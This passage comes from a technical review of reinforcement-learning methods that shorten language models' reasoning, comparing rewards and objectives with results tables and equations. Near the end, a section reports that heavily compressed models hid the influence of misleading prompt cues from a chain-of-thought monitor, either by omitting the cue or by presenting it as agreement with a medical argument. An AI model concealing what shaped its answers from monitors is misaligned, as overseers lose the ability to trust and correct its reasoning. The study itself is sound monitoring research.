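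Groups of 32 also require four times as much sampling per question as groups of eight, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing. *SALT* (2026) kept the total number of rollouts fixed and increased the group size from 2 to 256. GRPO and DAPO gained less and less from larger groups because the updates from different rollouts increasingly cancelled each other out. The paper's method, which reduces this cancellation, continued to improve. The gain from more rollouts per question therefore depends partly on how the update combines them.

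### Training on stale rollouts

The optimisation experiments concerned staleness, which is how much the model has changed since it generated a rollout. Large training systems often accept some staleness so they can generate new rollouts while the model trains on earlier ones.

Training on moderately stale rollouts converged faster without reducing accuracy for the first 800 steps. But there were warning signs. Entropy rose after about 400 steps, whereas it stayed near its starting value with fresh rollouts. With very stale rollouts, successful responses began to grow longer again. Wu and colleagues recommend fresh rollouts, especially for larger models, which they found more fragile.

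Early progress on stale data doesn't reliably predict later progress. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, varying the learning rate $\eta$ and the number of updates $S$ between refreshes of the model that generates rollouts. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so doubling the interval roughly halved it. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before collapse was roughly proportional to $1/\eta$. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a run that goes well for 800 steps may still collapse later.

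Other results are less favourable to stale data. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 4, 8 and 16 updates per batch of rollouts. After 1,600 updates, average accuracy was lower with 16 updates per batch than with 4 under GRPO, DAPO and GSPO.

The harm from old rollouts depends heavily on the objective. Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Prosperity Before Collapse*, trained models on rollouts that were at least 256 updates old. Ordinary GRPO learned slowly and reached lower accuracy. When they removed clipping, the model at first learned much faster, sometimes matching training on fresh data, and then collapsed. The old rollouts still contained useful information, but clipping had blocked much of it, particularly at tokens where the model was uncertain.

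Their remedy, M2PO, replaces the fixed clipping limits with a limit on the whole batch. For each token, it squares the logarithm of the probability ratio $\rho$:

$$M_2 = \text{mean}\big[(\log \rho)^2\big]$$

If the mean exceeds 0.04, the trainer looks at the tokens that ordinary clipping could affect and drops those with the largest values until the mean no longer exceeds that limit. This reduced the share of tokens removed from 1.22% to 0.06%, and training on old rollouts then matched training on fresh ones across models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) similarly found that much wider clipping limits restored strong early learning on old data. It traced the later collapse to tokens in failed responses that had already become much less likely under the current model.

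These studies trained models for accuracy, not brevity, but they suggest that Wu and colleagues' advice to use fresh rollouts applies to GRPO with ordinary clipping and might not apply to a different objective.

### Results on Qwen3 models

Wu and colleagues then applied their preferred recipe (truncation, easy questions, 24 rollouts per question and fresh data) to seven Qwen3 models. They adjusted the limits for each model, from a target of 6,000 tokens for the 4B Instruct model to 16,000 for the 4B Thinking model. The 30B models use only about 3 billion of their parameters for each token. The table gives the models' AIME 2025 results before and after training.

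| Model | Mean@8 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Average tokens | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3 → 24.6 | 26.7 → 36.7 | 14,900 → 8,900 | 640 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0 → 38.8 | 60.0 → 60.0 | 17,700 → 11,200 | 560 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4 → 46.7 | 66.7 → 70.0 | 9,100 → 4,800 | 1,440 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8 → 76.3 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 20,900 → 16,000 | 200 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.8 → 67.1 | 86.7 → 83.3 | 17,900 → 12,800 | 100 |
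| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60.8 → 60.8 | 83.3 → 76.7 | 6,900 → 5,100 | 600 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 84.2 → 86.3 | 96.7 → 96.7 | 17,300 → 14,800 | 120 |

Every model's responses became 14.5% to 47.3% shorter, and no model's average accuracy fell. DLER and on-policy SFT achieved much larger cuts of 70 to 80% on the DeepSeek models. Looser limits and short training runs probably explain part of the difference.

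The accuracy gains on the five largest models are too small to interpret. Each model answered 30 problems eight times, and the gains were zero to five extra correct responses out of 240. Pass@8 also fell only slightly, by one problem each for the 4B Thinking and 8B models and by two for the 30B Instruct model, but these drops resemble DLER's larger loss in Pass@16.

Bounhar and colleagues also used the 4B Thinking model, with nearly the same token limit as Wu and colleagues. They shortened its AIME 2025 responses by 56%, compared with 23% for Wu and colleagues, but the trained model scored one problem lower than the original. They trained for 1,305 steps with a batch size of 128, while Wu and colleagues used 200 steps and a batch size of 32, so the larger cut may be due to the extra training rather than a better choice of questions.

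### What the protocol can and cannot rank

Within this protocol, with the same truncation reward and objective, the choice of questions could determine whether training succeeded or collapsed. Most of the reward comparisons showed smaller effects. A claim that the objective matters more than the reward therefore omits the choice of questions, which can matter more than either. In practice, selecting easy questions helps less than the collapse suggests, because the full question set worked as well as the easy subset, so a developer who already uses a reasonable mixture avoids the problem.

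Wu and colleagues used GRPO throughout, so their study can't rank objectives. They didn't vary the normalisation, replace the loss or compare GRPO with DRPO, GDPO or on-policy SFT. The "optimization" in their subtitle means the age of the rollouts, which is a property of the training data under *DeepSeekMath*'s definitions.

Their reward comparison limits what the DLER team's penalty swap can establish. The DLER team tested with one generous token budget, so its swap could not reveal a ranking that changes with the budget. It also left out Kimi's reward, which did the most damage at 32,000 tokens under GRPO. Training with Kimi's reward under DLER's recipe, and testing at every budget, would show whether better optimisation removes that damage or the reward itself causes it.

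## When does the design of the reward still change the result?

The strongest evidence that reward design matters comes from studies that change only the reward and keep the training algorithm fixed. If two rewards give very different results under one algorithm, the choice matters at least to developers who use that algorithm. It is harder to tell whether the choice would still matter under a better algorithm, because few teams have tried the same rewards under both.

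### Length penalties on wrong answers

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* has the widest comparison of this kind. Its team tried 11 reward configurations on Qwen3-1.7B, always with standard GRPO, 16 rollouts per question, 1,200 training steps and the same 15,000 or so mathematics problems. Many of the rewards fit one formula:

$$R = C + \alpha\,C\,f(n) - \beta\,(1-C)\,f(n), \qquad f(n) = 1 - \frac{n}{L}$$

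Here $L$ is the maximum length, 8,192 tokens. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets a bonus for short correct answers, and $\beta$ is supposed to set a penalty for long wrong ones. The team held $\alpha$ at 0.3 and varied $\beta$. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 in per cent, followed by the average number of tokens. The original model scored 88.8% with an average of 5,553 tokens.

| Step | β = 0, first run | β = 0, second run | β = 0.01 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 |
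|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6 / 4,678 | 87.8 / 2,778 | 87.8 / 2,879 | 88.0 / 3,366 | 86.8 / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0 / 3,937 | 80.6 / 1,634 | 76.0 / 1,598 | 83.8 / 1,823 | 87.6 / 2,912 |
| 800 | 87.0 / 2,977 | 67.8 / 970 | 65.4 / 1,005 | 62.8 / 832 | 82.8 / 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4 / 2,255 | 59.6 / 591 | 65.8 / 901 | 61.8 / 991 | 66.2 / 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive $\beta$ collapsed, even at 0.01, which is 30 times weaker than the bonus for correct answers. One of the two runs with $\beta$ at zero collapsed as well.

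The team attributes the collapse to two effects. In a group with both right and wrong answers, a long wrong answer scores slightly below a short wrong one, and the effect of this small difference adds up over many steps. In a group where all 16 answers are wrong, the rewards differ only by length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales this difference up to full size however small $\beta$ is. About 2.8% of groups are all wrong on questions the model solves 20% of the time. With $\beta$ at zero, all the answers in such a group score the same, so the group produces no update.

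The proof's further claim that advantages grow without limit as the lengths converge is wrong. With two rollouts the advantages are always +1 and −1, and with 16 they can't exceed about 3.9. The fact that $\beta$ cancels is enough to explain why a tiny penalty could act like a large one.

The sign in the formula is a more serious problem. The formula subtracts $\beta(1 - n/L)$ from the reward for wrong answers, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens loses more than one of 8,000. If the training code matches the printed formula, the $\beta$ term encouraged long wrong answers and can't have made responses shorter. The results are consistent with this, since the run with $\beta$ at 0.10 kept the longest responses of the three and collapsed last. The bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of the shortening. All five runs shared it, and GRPO also magnifies it when every answer in a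 group is correct.

GRPO-LEAD, another of the 11 configurations, also counts against the explanation. It gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet it collapsed to 55.8% accuracy with 1,005 tokens. The study is good evidence that many continuous length rewards fail under standard GRPO, but it doesn't establish that wrong answers are the reason.

The proposed method, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), gives a length reward only to correct answers and adjusts that reward in two ways. It measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a minimum of 512 tokens. It also starts $\alpha$ at 0.02, raises it in steps of 2% while accuracy holds up, and lowers it in steps of 5% if accuracy drops by two points or more.

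| Reward | MATH-500 (% / tokens) | AIME 2025 (% / tokens) | OlympiadBench (% / tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8 / 5,553 | 30.0 / 13,298 | 55.3 / 9,579 |
| Correctness only | 88.8 / 4,091 | 33.3 / 11,836 | 56.2 / 7,982 |
| Same penalty for right and wrong answers | 68.0 / 561 | 0.0 / 1,810 | 32.5 / 1,222 |
| Fixed bonus for correct answers, stable run | 84.4 / 2,255 | 10.0 / 8,191 | 33.2 / 4,767 |
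| ACOER | 88.4 / 2,134 | 36.7 / 8,922 | 55.3 / 5,177 |

With the same optimiser, the choice of reward determined whether the model remained useful. ACOER cut MATH-500 responses by 62% with almost no loss of accuracy overall, although it lost 3.8 points on the hardest of the five difficulty levels. The "stable" run with a fixed bonus had already lost 22 points on OlympiadBench, which has harder problems.

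It is unclear how much of this is due to the adaptive parts. The results for ACOER come from a single run, and the fixed bonus also avoided collapse in one of two runs. Lowering $\alpha$ has no effect in groups where every answer is correct, because $\alpha$ cancels there too.

A defender of the objective can argue that normalisation caused the collapse. All 11 configurations used GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, and without it a coefficient of 0.01 would have remained small. Wang's household agents support this argument because they collapsed at every coefficient until Wang removed the division. Nobody has repeated the ACOER comparison without the division. The ACOER team describes its aim as finding which rewards are safe under standard GRPO, so developers who change the normalisation may have more rewards to choose from.

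### Penalising part of a response

Most length rewards lower the value of a whole response, so the step that solved the problem loses as much as the fifth check of the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the penalty among the steps instead. Their method, SWAP (Step-wise Adaptive Penalization), works as follows:

1. Split the reasoning into chunks of about 350 tokens.
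2. After each chunk, measure the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The change since the previous chunk is that chunk's gain, $g_k$.
3. Take the median length of the group's correct responses as the target. A correct response of $n$ tokens that exceeds the target $n^*$ receives a total penalty of $P = (n - n^*)/n^*$.
4. Divide $P$ among the chunks in proportion to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, so that the chunks with the smallest gains take most of it. The constant $\tau$ sets how unequal the shares are.

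Chunks also earn a reward for raising the log-probability above its previous best. To check whether this score identifies useful steps, Li and colleagues deleted single chunks from 570 correct responses and let the model continue without them. Deleting a high-scoring chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, compared with 5.5 for a random chunk and 1.3 for a low-scoring one.

They then varied the reward on the 1.5B DeepSeek model and averaged the results over four mathematics benchmarks, one science benchmark and one programming benchmark:

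| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3 | 9,988 |
| Correctness, with a penalty on the whole response | 42.6 | 5,146 |
| Correctness and step rewards, no penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| Correctness and step rewards, fixed penalty per step | 42.7 | 2,930 |
| Correctness and step rewards, penalty spread evenly | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| Correctness and step rewards, penalty weighted by gain (SWAP) | 46.5 | 4,367 |

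The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the penalty is divided among the steps. Weighting the penalty by gain reduced token use by 21% at the same accuracy, an improvement that came from reward design alone.

Adding the step rewards produced the larger accuracy gain, but it also affects the objective. The trainer normalises step rewards over correct responses only. Each token's advantage includes the rewards of later steps, so the advantage varies within a response.

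On Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning without a length reward reached 77.4% with 6,975 tokens, and SWAP reached 77.6% with 4,324. SWAP mainly reduced the token count, since reinforcement learning alone accounts for nearly all the gain over the original model's 75.9%.

Li and colleagues didn't compare SWAP with DLER. On AIME 2024, the two 1.5B models have almost the same accuracy, 34.0% for SWAP and 34.4% for DLER, but SWAP shortened responses by 61% and DLER by 79%. The teams' tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but DLER's plain truncation with better optimisation appears to shorten responses at least as much as SWAP at similar accuracy.

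Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, allow a more direct comparison. APR stands for Anchor-based Process Reward. It finds the first sentence in the reasoning that states the final answer and penalises only the $T$ tokens that follow:

$$R = C\,(1 - \beta\,T)$$

This design relies on a model rarely changing its answer once it has one. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's first complete answer agreed with its final one 96% of the time. Yet the text after the first complete answer made up about 40% of its reasoning, whether the answer was right or wrong. With $\beta$ at 0.0002, a correct response with 1,400 tokens after its first complete answer earns a reward of 0.72.

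Chang and colleagues tested their models and several released ones, including DLER, under a limit of 8,192 tokens. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover AIME 2024, AMC, MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Model | 1.5B accuracy (%) | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy (%) | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.7 | 5,195 | 55.2 | 4,931 |
| LASER-DE | 49.5 | 3,208 | 63.2 | 2,783 |
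| L1-Max | 51.4 | 2,436 | 60.8 | 2,773 |
| APR | 52.0 | 2,449 | 61.6 | 2,137 |
| DLER | 54.9 | 2,508 | 64.6 | 2,196 |

DLER was about three points more accurate than APR at both model sizes and used only 2 to 3% more tokens. APR did cut more of the text it targets, the reasoning after the first answer, which made up 14% of its 1.5B model's reasoning compared with 23% for DLER. But this more precise removal didn't produce a better model than cutting every response at 4,000 tokens with a good training recipe. APR might catch up with more training, since its 1.5B model used roughly 256,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of DLER's total.

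Chang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model with the same APR reward under two algorithms, GRPO and DAPO. GRPO needed 250 steps to match the accuracy that DAPO reached in 50, and 600 steps to match DAPO's response length at step 50. They attribute DAPO's advantage to its penalty for overlong responses, which is part of the reward, so the difference may not come from the optimiser.

### Deciding which questions need more reasoning

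Rewards such as ALP assume that harder questions need longer reasoning. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked this in *To Think or Not to Think* by sampling 64 responses per question from three Qwen3 models. Response length was only weakly related to accuracy on questions that a model solved more than 75% of the time, or at most 25% of the time. On the questions in between, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct responses and lower for shorter or longer responses. This is a correlation, and some responses may be long because the model had already gone wrong.

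They also trained models with a penalty proportional to length on every response, right or wrong. Qwen3-4B's responses first became shorter and then grew again, mainly because the wrong ones got longer. In the ACOER study, the same kind of penalty with a smaller coefficient had made Qwen3-1.7B's responses collapse to a few hundred tokens. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine how training fails.

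Their own method, CARE (Contrastive Accuracy Reward Estimation), lets each group of rollouts decide whether to reward or penalise length. It sorts the 16 rollouts by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter eight with that of the longer eight:

$$R = C + d\,\frac{n}{L}, \qquad d = \begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the shorter half is more accurate}\\ 0 & \text{if the halves tie}\\ +1 & \text{if the longer half is more accurate}\end{cases}$$

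If six of the eight shorter answers are correct and only three of the eight longer ones are, the trainer penalises length on that question. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the halves tie and the length term disappears. GRPO's division does the most harm when a group's rewards differ only because of length, so CARE avoids that case without changing the objective.

The direction is noisy because it comes from a single group of 16 responses. When He and colleagues recalculated it from a random half of the responses, about a quarter of the non-zero directions changed. Their agreement figures imply that CARE applied a length term to at most about 27% of questions on the smallest model and about 20% on the other two.

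They compared it with GRPO, ALP and DAST (another difficulty-based method) on three recent competitions and MATH-500. Each cell gives the average accuracy in per cent and the average number of tokens.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.1 / 11,586 | 52.7 / 11,078 | 52.9 / 11,200 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 41.2 / 9,049 | 54.8 / 7,767 | 58.6 / 8,371 |
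| ALP | 42.3 / 9,862 | 54.9 / 7,389 | 58.8 / 8,292 |
| DAST | 38.6 / 11,938 | 44.1 / 11,811 | 57.0 / 9,350 |
| CARE | 43.8 / 8,154 | 57.4 / 6,907 | 59.6 / 7,707 |

CARE had the best average accuracy and the shortest responses at every size. Compared with GRPO, it was 1.0 to 2.6 points more accurate and used 8 to 11% fewer tokens. Plain GRPO had already shortened responses by 22 to 30%, probably because the 6,144-token training limit acted as a hidden length penalty.

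A stronger optimiser would probably reduce CARE's lead. The runs made 16 updates from each batch of rollouts with ordinary clipping limits, so raising the upper limit might have helped every method. Dynamic sampling that filters on correctness would also discard the groups in which every answer is correct, where ALP applies its penalty at full strength. But DLER's recipe has no equivalent to CARE's choice of direction on partly solved questions, so some of CARE's gain might remain.

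### Length control in developers' recipes

Besides the reports on *Kimi k1.5* and *Mellum2*, two others from 2026 describe length rewards. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 15-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, trained on mathematics, programming, puzzles, instruction following and function calling. It is especially useful because it compares two length penalties under a fairly strong optimiser. The optimiser is GSPO, which clips whole responses, with a higher upper clipping limit and dynamic sampling.

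The standard penalty starts at 14,000 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at the limit of 16,000. The difficulty-aware version multiplies a correct response's penalty by the share of correct responses in its group, while wrong responses keep the full penalty.

Suppose the model solves a hard question in two of eight rollouts. One correct solution is short, the other is 15,500 tokens long, and the wrong answers are all under 14,000 tokens. The standard penalty reduces the long solution's reward from 1 to 0.25, which group normalisation converts to an advantage of +0.28. The difficulty-aware penalty reduces the reward only to 0.81, which gives an advantage of +1.48, so training reinforces the long solution about five times as strongly.

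| Model | AIME 2025 (% / tokens) | GPQA (% / tokens) | MMLU-Pro (% / tokens) | LiveCodeBench (% / tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 73.3 / 16,600 | 68.8 / 10,500 | 76.4 / 3,500 | 61.4 / 14,900 |
| Standard penalty | 71.7 / 11,100 | 68.9 / 4,500 | 75.6 / 1,500 | 67.7 / 7,000 |
| Difficulty-aware penalty | 78.3 / 11,300 | 69.8 / 5,800 | 77.3 / 1,900 | 70.8 / 7,400 |

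The new penalty raised accuracy on all four benchmarks. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, token use also rose by over a quarter, so those gains may only be a move along the accuracy–length frontier. On AIME, accuracy rose 6.6 points with 2% more tokens, and on the programming benchmark it rose 3.1 points with 6% more.

Pardinas and colleagues averaged two training runs and sampled 600 AIME answers per version, which is more careful than most work in this area, but five of the 30 AIME problems account for most of the gain. They also grouped problems by how often the model with the standard penalty solved them. Some of the improvement on the problems it solved least often could therefore be chance, because a second model would tend to do better on problems where the first had been unlucky.

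This is the best evidence that a reward can still matter after the optimiser is upgraded. It isn't a test under DLER's full recipe, because GSPO still normalises within each group. DLER's own trial of difficulty-aware limits had mixed results.

The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) compares six reward designs on a very different task, predicting an online shopper's next search from past behaviour, while leaving GRPO's policy update unchanged. With an additive length penalty on every response, the model learned to skip its reasoning, and its predicted queries eventually lost their connection to the shopper's behaviour.

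The final design sets a length budget at a low quantile of the lengths of only those rollouts whose queries pass a quality check. It then multiplies each response's quality score by a factor that shrinks as the response exceeds the budget. Responses get no extra reward for being further below the budget. Compared with a reward for quality alone, this design raised query quality from 73.2% to 78.6%, cut serious failures from 3.6% to 1.6% and reduced median reasoning from 62 tokens to 14.

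Shopping queries have no single correct answer, so a language model supplies part of the quality score. A reward for brevity is riskier here than in mathematics, because a short generic query can get a high score without being good. Better normalisation wouldn't fix a reward that scores the wrong thing. But the final evaluation appears to use the same kind of model-based scoring, so some of the gain may come from the trained model learning to score well rather than to write better queries.

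### What a shorter chain of thought still reveals

Accuracy and length don't measure whether the reasoning is still useful to someone checking the model. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B in a shared set-up with three length rewards: ThinkPrune's truncation, L1's target length and Kimi's group penalty. They tested the L1 models with prompts asking for 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which makes 15 trained settings across the three base models.

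They define faithfulness as how well the chain of thought helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Other language models act as the observers. For example, an observer sees how the model judged one patient's risk of diabetes, then predicts its answer for a similar patient, with and without reading the reasoning. If $a_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the reasoning and $a_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

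$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provides.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to around 21%. Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's by 75% and lowered its score from 32.7% to 23.0%.

Truncation shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without lowering either model's score. Kimi's penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% while raising the model's score from 29.8% to 33.1%. L1 accounts for at least eight of the 11 drops in score, but it was used in nine of the 15 settings and often compressed reasoning heavily, so the comparison doesn't show how the three designs rank at equal reasoning lengths.

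The main cause was inconsistency in the answers. Changes in faithfulness correlated much more strongly with changes in how often a model repeated its most common answer (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). Before training, Olmo3-7B said yes to every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no to 99% of the others. After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, it said yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. It still named glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but glucose level no longer predicted its answers well.

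A better optimiser might reduce this loss if unstable training causes the inconsistency. Lewis-Lim and colleagues varied only the length reward, so they can't separate the optimiser's effect from the reward's.

Monitorability is whether someone who reads only the chain of thought can tell that an outside influence changed the answer. To measure it, researchers added cues to the prompt and asked another model, the monitor, to detect their effect. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often the monitor catches a real influence with how often it correctly finds none.

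When the cue was the user's opinion, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. A single sentence is often enough to reveal that influence. The second test used medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favour a wrong answer. The score fell by 0.1 or less in most settings, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including a fall from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

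The drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on how long that reasoning ended up. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with truncation, but scored 0.49 compared with Qwen3-8B's 0.83.

The strongest compression hid the influence of the misleading remark in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the remark. Among its responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor classified 40% as ignoring the remark, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument for the same answer. This happened in 37% of its responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 11%.

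## Is there a real line between objective and reward?

Reward and objective are easy to tell apart in a program because different lines of code compute them, but the mathematical distinction is less clear. Several changes that papers present as better objectives affect training exactly as a different reward would, and adding a length penalty to the reward changes the objective in its original sense, the quantity being maximised. When changing the reward and changing the objective are equivalent, no experiment can show that one matters more.

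### When changing the advantages changes the reward

When each response to a question earns a reward of 1 or 0, the model has some probability $p$ of earning the 1. Under a truncation reward, $p$ is the probability of a correct answer within the length limit. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that many training methods amount to maximising some function of $p$.

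The argument starts from the gradient of a response's log-probability. Averaged over correct responses, this gradient equals $\nabla p / p$, and averaged over wrong ones it equals $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Suppose a method multiplies the average for correct responses by $\omega_+(p)$ and subtracts the average for wrong ones multiplied by $\omega_-(p)$. With many samples, its update is then

$$F'(p)\,\nabla p, \qquad F'(p) = \frac{\omega_+(p)}{p} + \frac{\omega_-(p)}{1-p}$$

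This is the gradient of $F(p)$, so the method maximises $F(p)$, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues call a surrogate reward. If the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, both weights are $p(1-p)$. Then $F'(p) = 1$, and the method maximises $p$ itself, the plain expected reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$F'(p) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad F(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

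Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, independently reached the same result and added an exact formula for small groups. They also show that training on the average of a question's correct responses while ignoring the wrong ones maximises something close to $\log p$. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately adopts $\log p$ as its objective.

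The table gives the weight $F'(p)$ for each function. The row for 16 rollouts comes from Davis and Recht's formula.

| Weight on a question | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, unlimited rollouts | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 3.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Logarithm of p | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

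A weight of 10 doesn't make the update ten times as large as on other questions, because $p$ has little room to rise when it is already 0.99. In a simple model where one parameter sets the log-odds of success, $\nabla p$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$. A question at $p = 0.99$ then gets 4% of the update that a question at $p = 0.5$ gets under plain expected reward, and 20% under GRPO with unlimited rollouts.

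All these functions rise with $p$, so none of them changes which responses to a question are better. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) proves a version of this. For the correct answer, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and maximum-likelihood training all move the model in the same direction. They differ only in how much weight they give each question.

Sampling some questions more often could have the same effect, so the change is also equivalent to a change in the data. In an example from Thrampoulidis and colleagues, multiplying GRPO's update by the share of wrong rollouts, so that hard questions count for more, maximises $\arcsin\sqrt{p} + \sqrt{p(1-p)}$. They regard this as effectively the same as the prioritised sampling in *Kimi k1.5*, which draws hard questions more often. The same intervention can therefore be described as a new advantage, a new reward or a new way of choosing questions.

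Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. For a sufficiently flexible model, they all have the same optimum, $p = 1$ on every question. Efficiency training stops well short of that optimum, usually after a few hundred steps and with a limit too tight for some questions, so the weights can still affect the result.

### What the two best-known methods maximise

Because of this equivalence, the evidence for the claim about objectives can also be read as evidence about reward design. DLER's batch normalisation gives all questions equal weight, so apart from clipping and other finite-sample effects, it replaces $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with $p$. The resulting three points of accuracy could just as accurately be attributed to a different transformation of the reward.

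On-policy SFT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, gives the same result. Its weights of 1 and 0 give $\omega_+ = p$ and $\omega_- = 0$, so again $F'(p) = 1$. The method therefore maximises the plain expected truncation reward, up to a scaling factor. If the trainer instead averaged over each question's kept responses, the method would maximise approximately $\log p$ and give much more weight to questions the model rarely solves within the length limit.

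DLER and on-policy SFT therefore maximise almost the same quantity, the probability of a correct answer within 4,000 or 3,500 tokens. Both removed a weighting that GRPO had added to the simplest objective, rather than inventing a better objective.

### Objectives that turn into length rewards

The functions above reweight questions without favouring short responses. Other changes to the objective do favour short responses, and these amount to length rewards.

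GRPO's division by response length can be written as a reward. If we ignore the division by the standard deviation, a correct response of length $n$ contributes $(1-p)/n$ and a wrong one contributes $-p/n$, where $p$ is the fraction of sampled responses that are correct. A trainer would get the same contributions by leaving out the division by length and using these values as the rewards. These rewards favour short correct answers and long wrong ones, as GRPO does.

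Textbooks treat the discount factor $\gamma$ as part of the objective. It multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps later by $\gamma^t$. A language model receives its reward only at the end, so discounting multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma^K$, where $K$ is the number of reasoning tokens. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, a reward of 1 shrinks to 0.67 after 4,000 tokens and 0.45 after 8,000, which from the numbers alone looks like a length penalty.

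Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason for it. If $L$ is the average length of successful responses, the discounted objective is approximately

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the shortest of the most accurate ones. The proof assumes a finite set of policies, and the safe range of $\gamma$ depends on the task. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues search for the strongest discount that doesn't lower training accuracy.

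They trained four models with GRPO, with and without the discount. The last two rows average over AMC 2023, AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench.

| Model and test | Accuracy, without → with discount (%) | Tokens, without → with discount |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 91.1 → 91.1 | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64.8 → 64.6 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9 → 81.1 | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 → 24.8 | 328 → 258 |
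| Qwen2.5-14B, four tests | 30.6 → 33.1 | 737 → 601 |
| Phi-4, four tests | 32.6 → 36.5 | 1,003 → 636 |

The results on GSM8K and MATH average three training runs per condition, so they are unusually reliable for this field. The larger models' accuracy gains come mostly from AMC, where about four more correct answers out of 40 account for nearly ten points. None of these models writes the very long reasoning chains that DLER and on-policy SFT started from, so there was less to cut.

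Discounting every token, including those of the final answer, lowered GSM8K scores by 0.5 to 1 point because the model sometimes dropped required tags or even zeros from large numbers. Ayoub and colleagues added a KL penalty towards a recent copy of the model to stop the model from learning to end its reasoning too early.

The effect of a discount also depends on whether the trainer applies it before or after normalisation. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, point out that if the trainer discounts first, GRPO's normalisation magnifies the tiny differences that the discount creates among correct answers, which can produce a full-sized push towards brevity. If the trainer normalises first, the advantages in a group of correct answers are all zero, so the same $\gamma$ has no effect.

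Kassenaar and colleagues drop the standard deviation and give the model three modes to choose from, each with its own starting reward and discount. Averaged over three runs, their 1.5B model used 41% fewer tokens on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell from 79.6% before training to 78.2%.

**An average token budget.** A constraint is an obvious example of an objective-level change. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, maximise accuracy on condition that responses average no more than $B$ tokens. To enforce this, they use the standard technique of putting a price $\lambda$ on excess length:

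$$R = C - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{n-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

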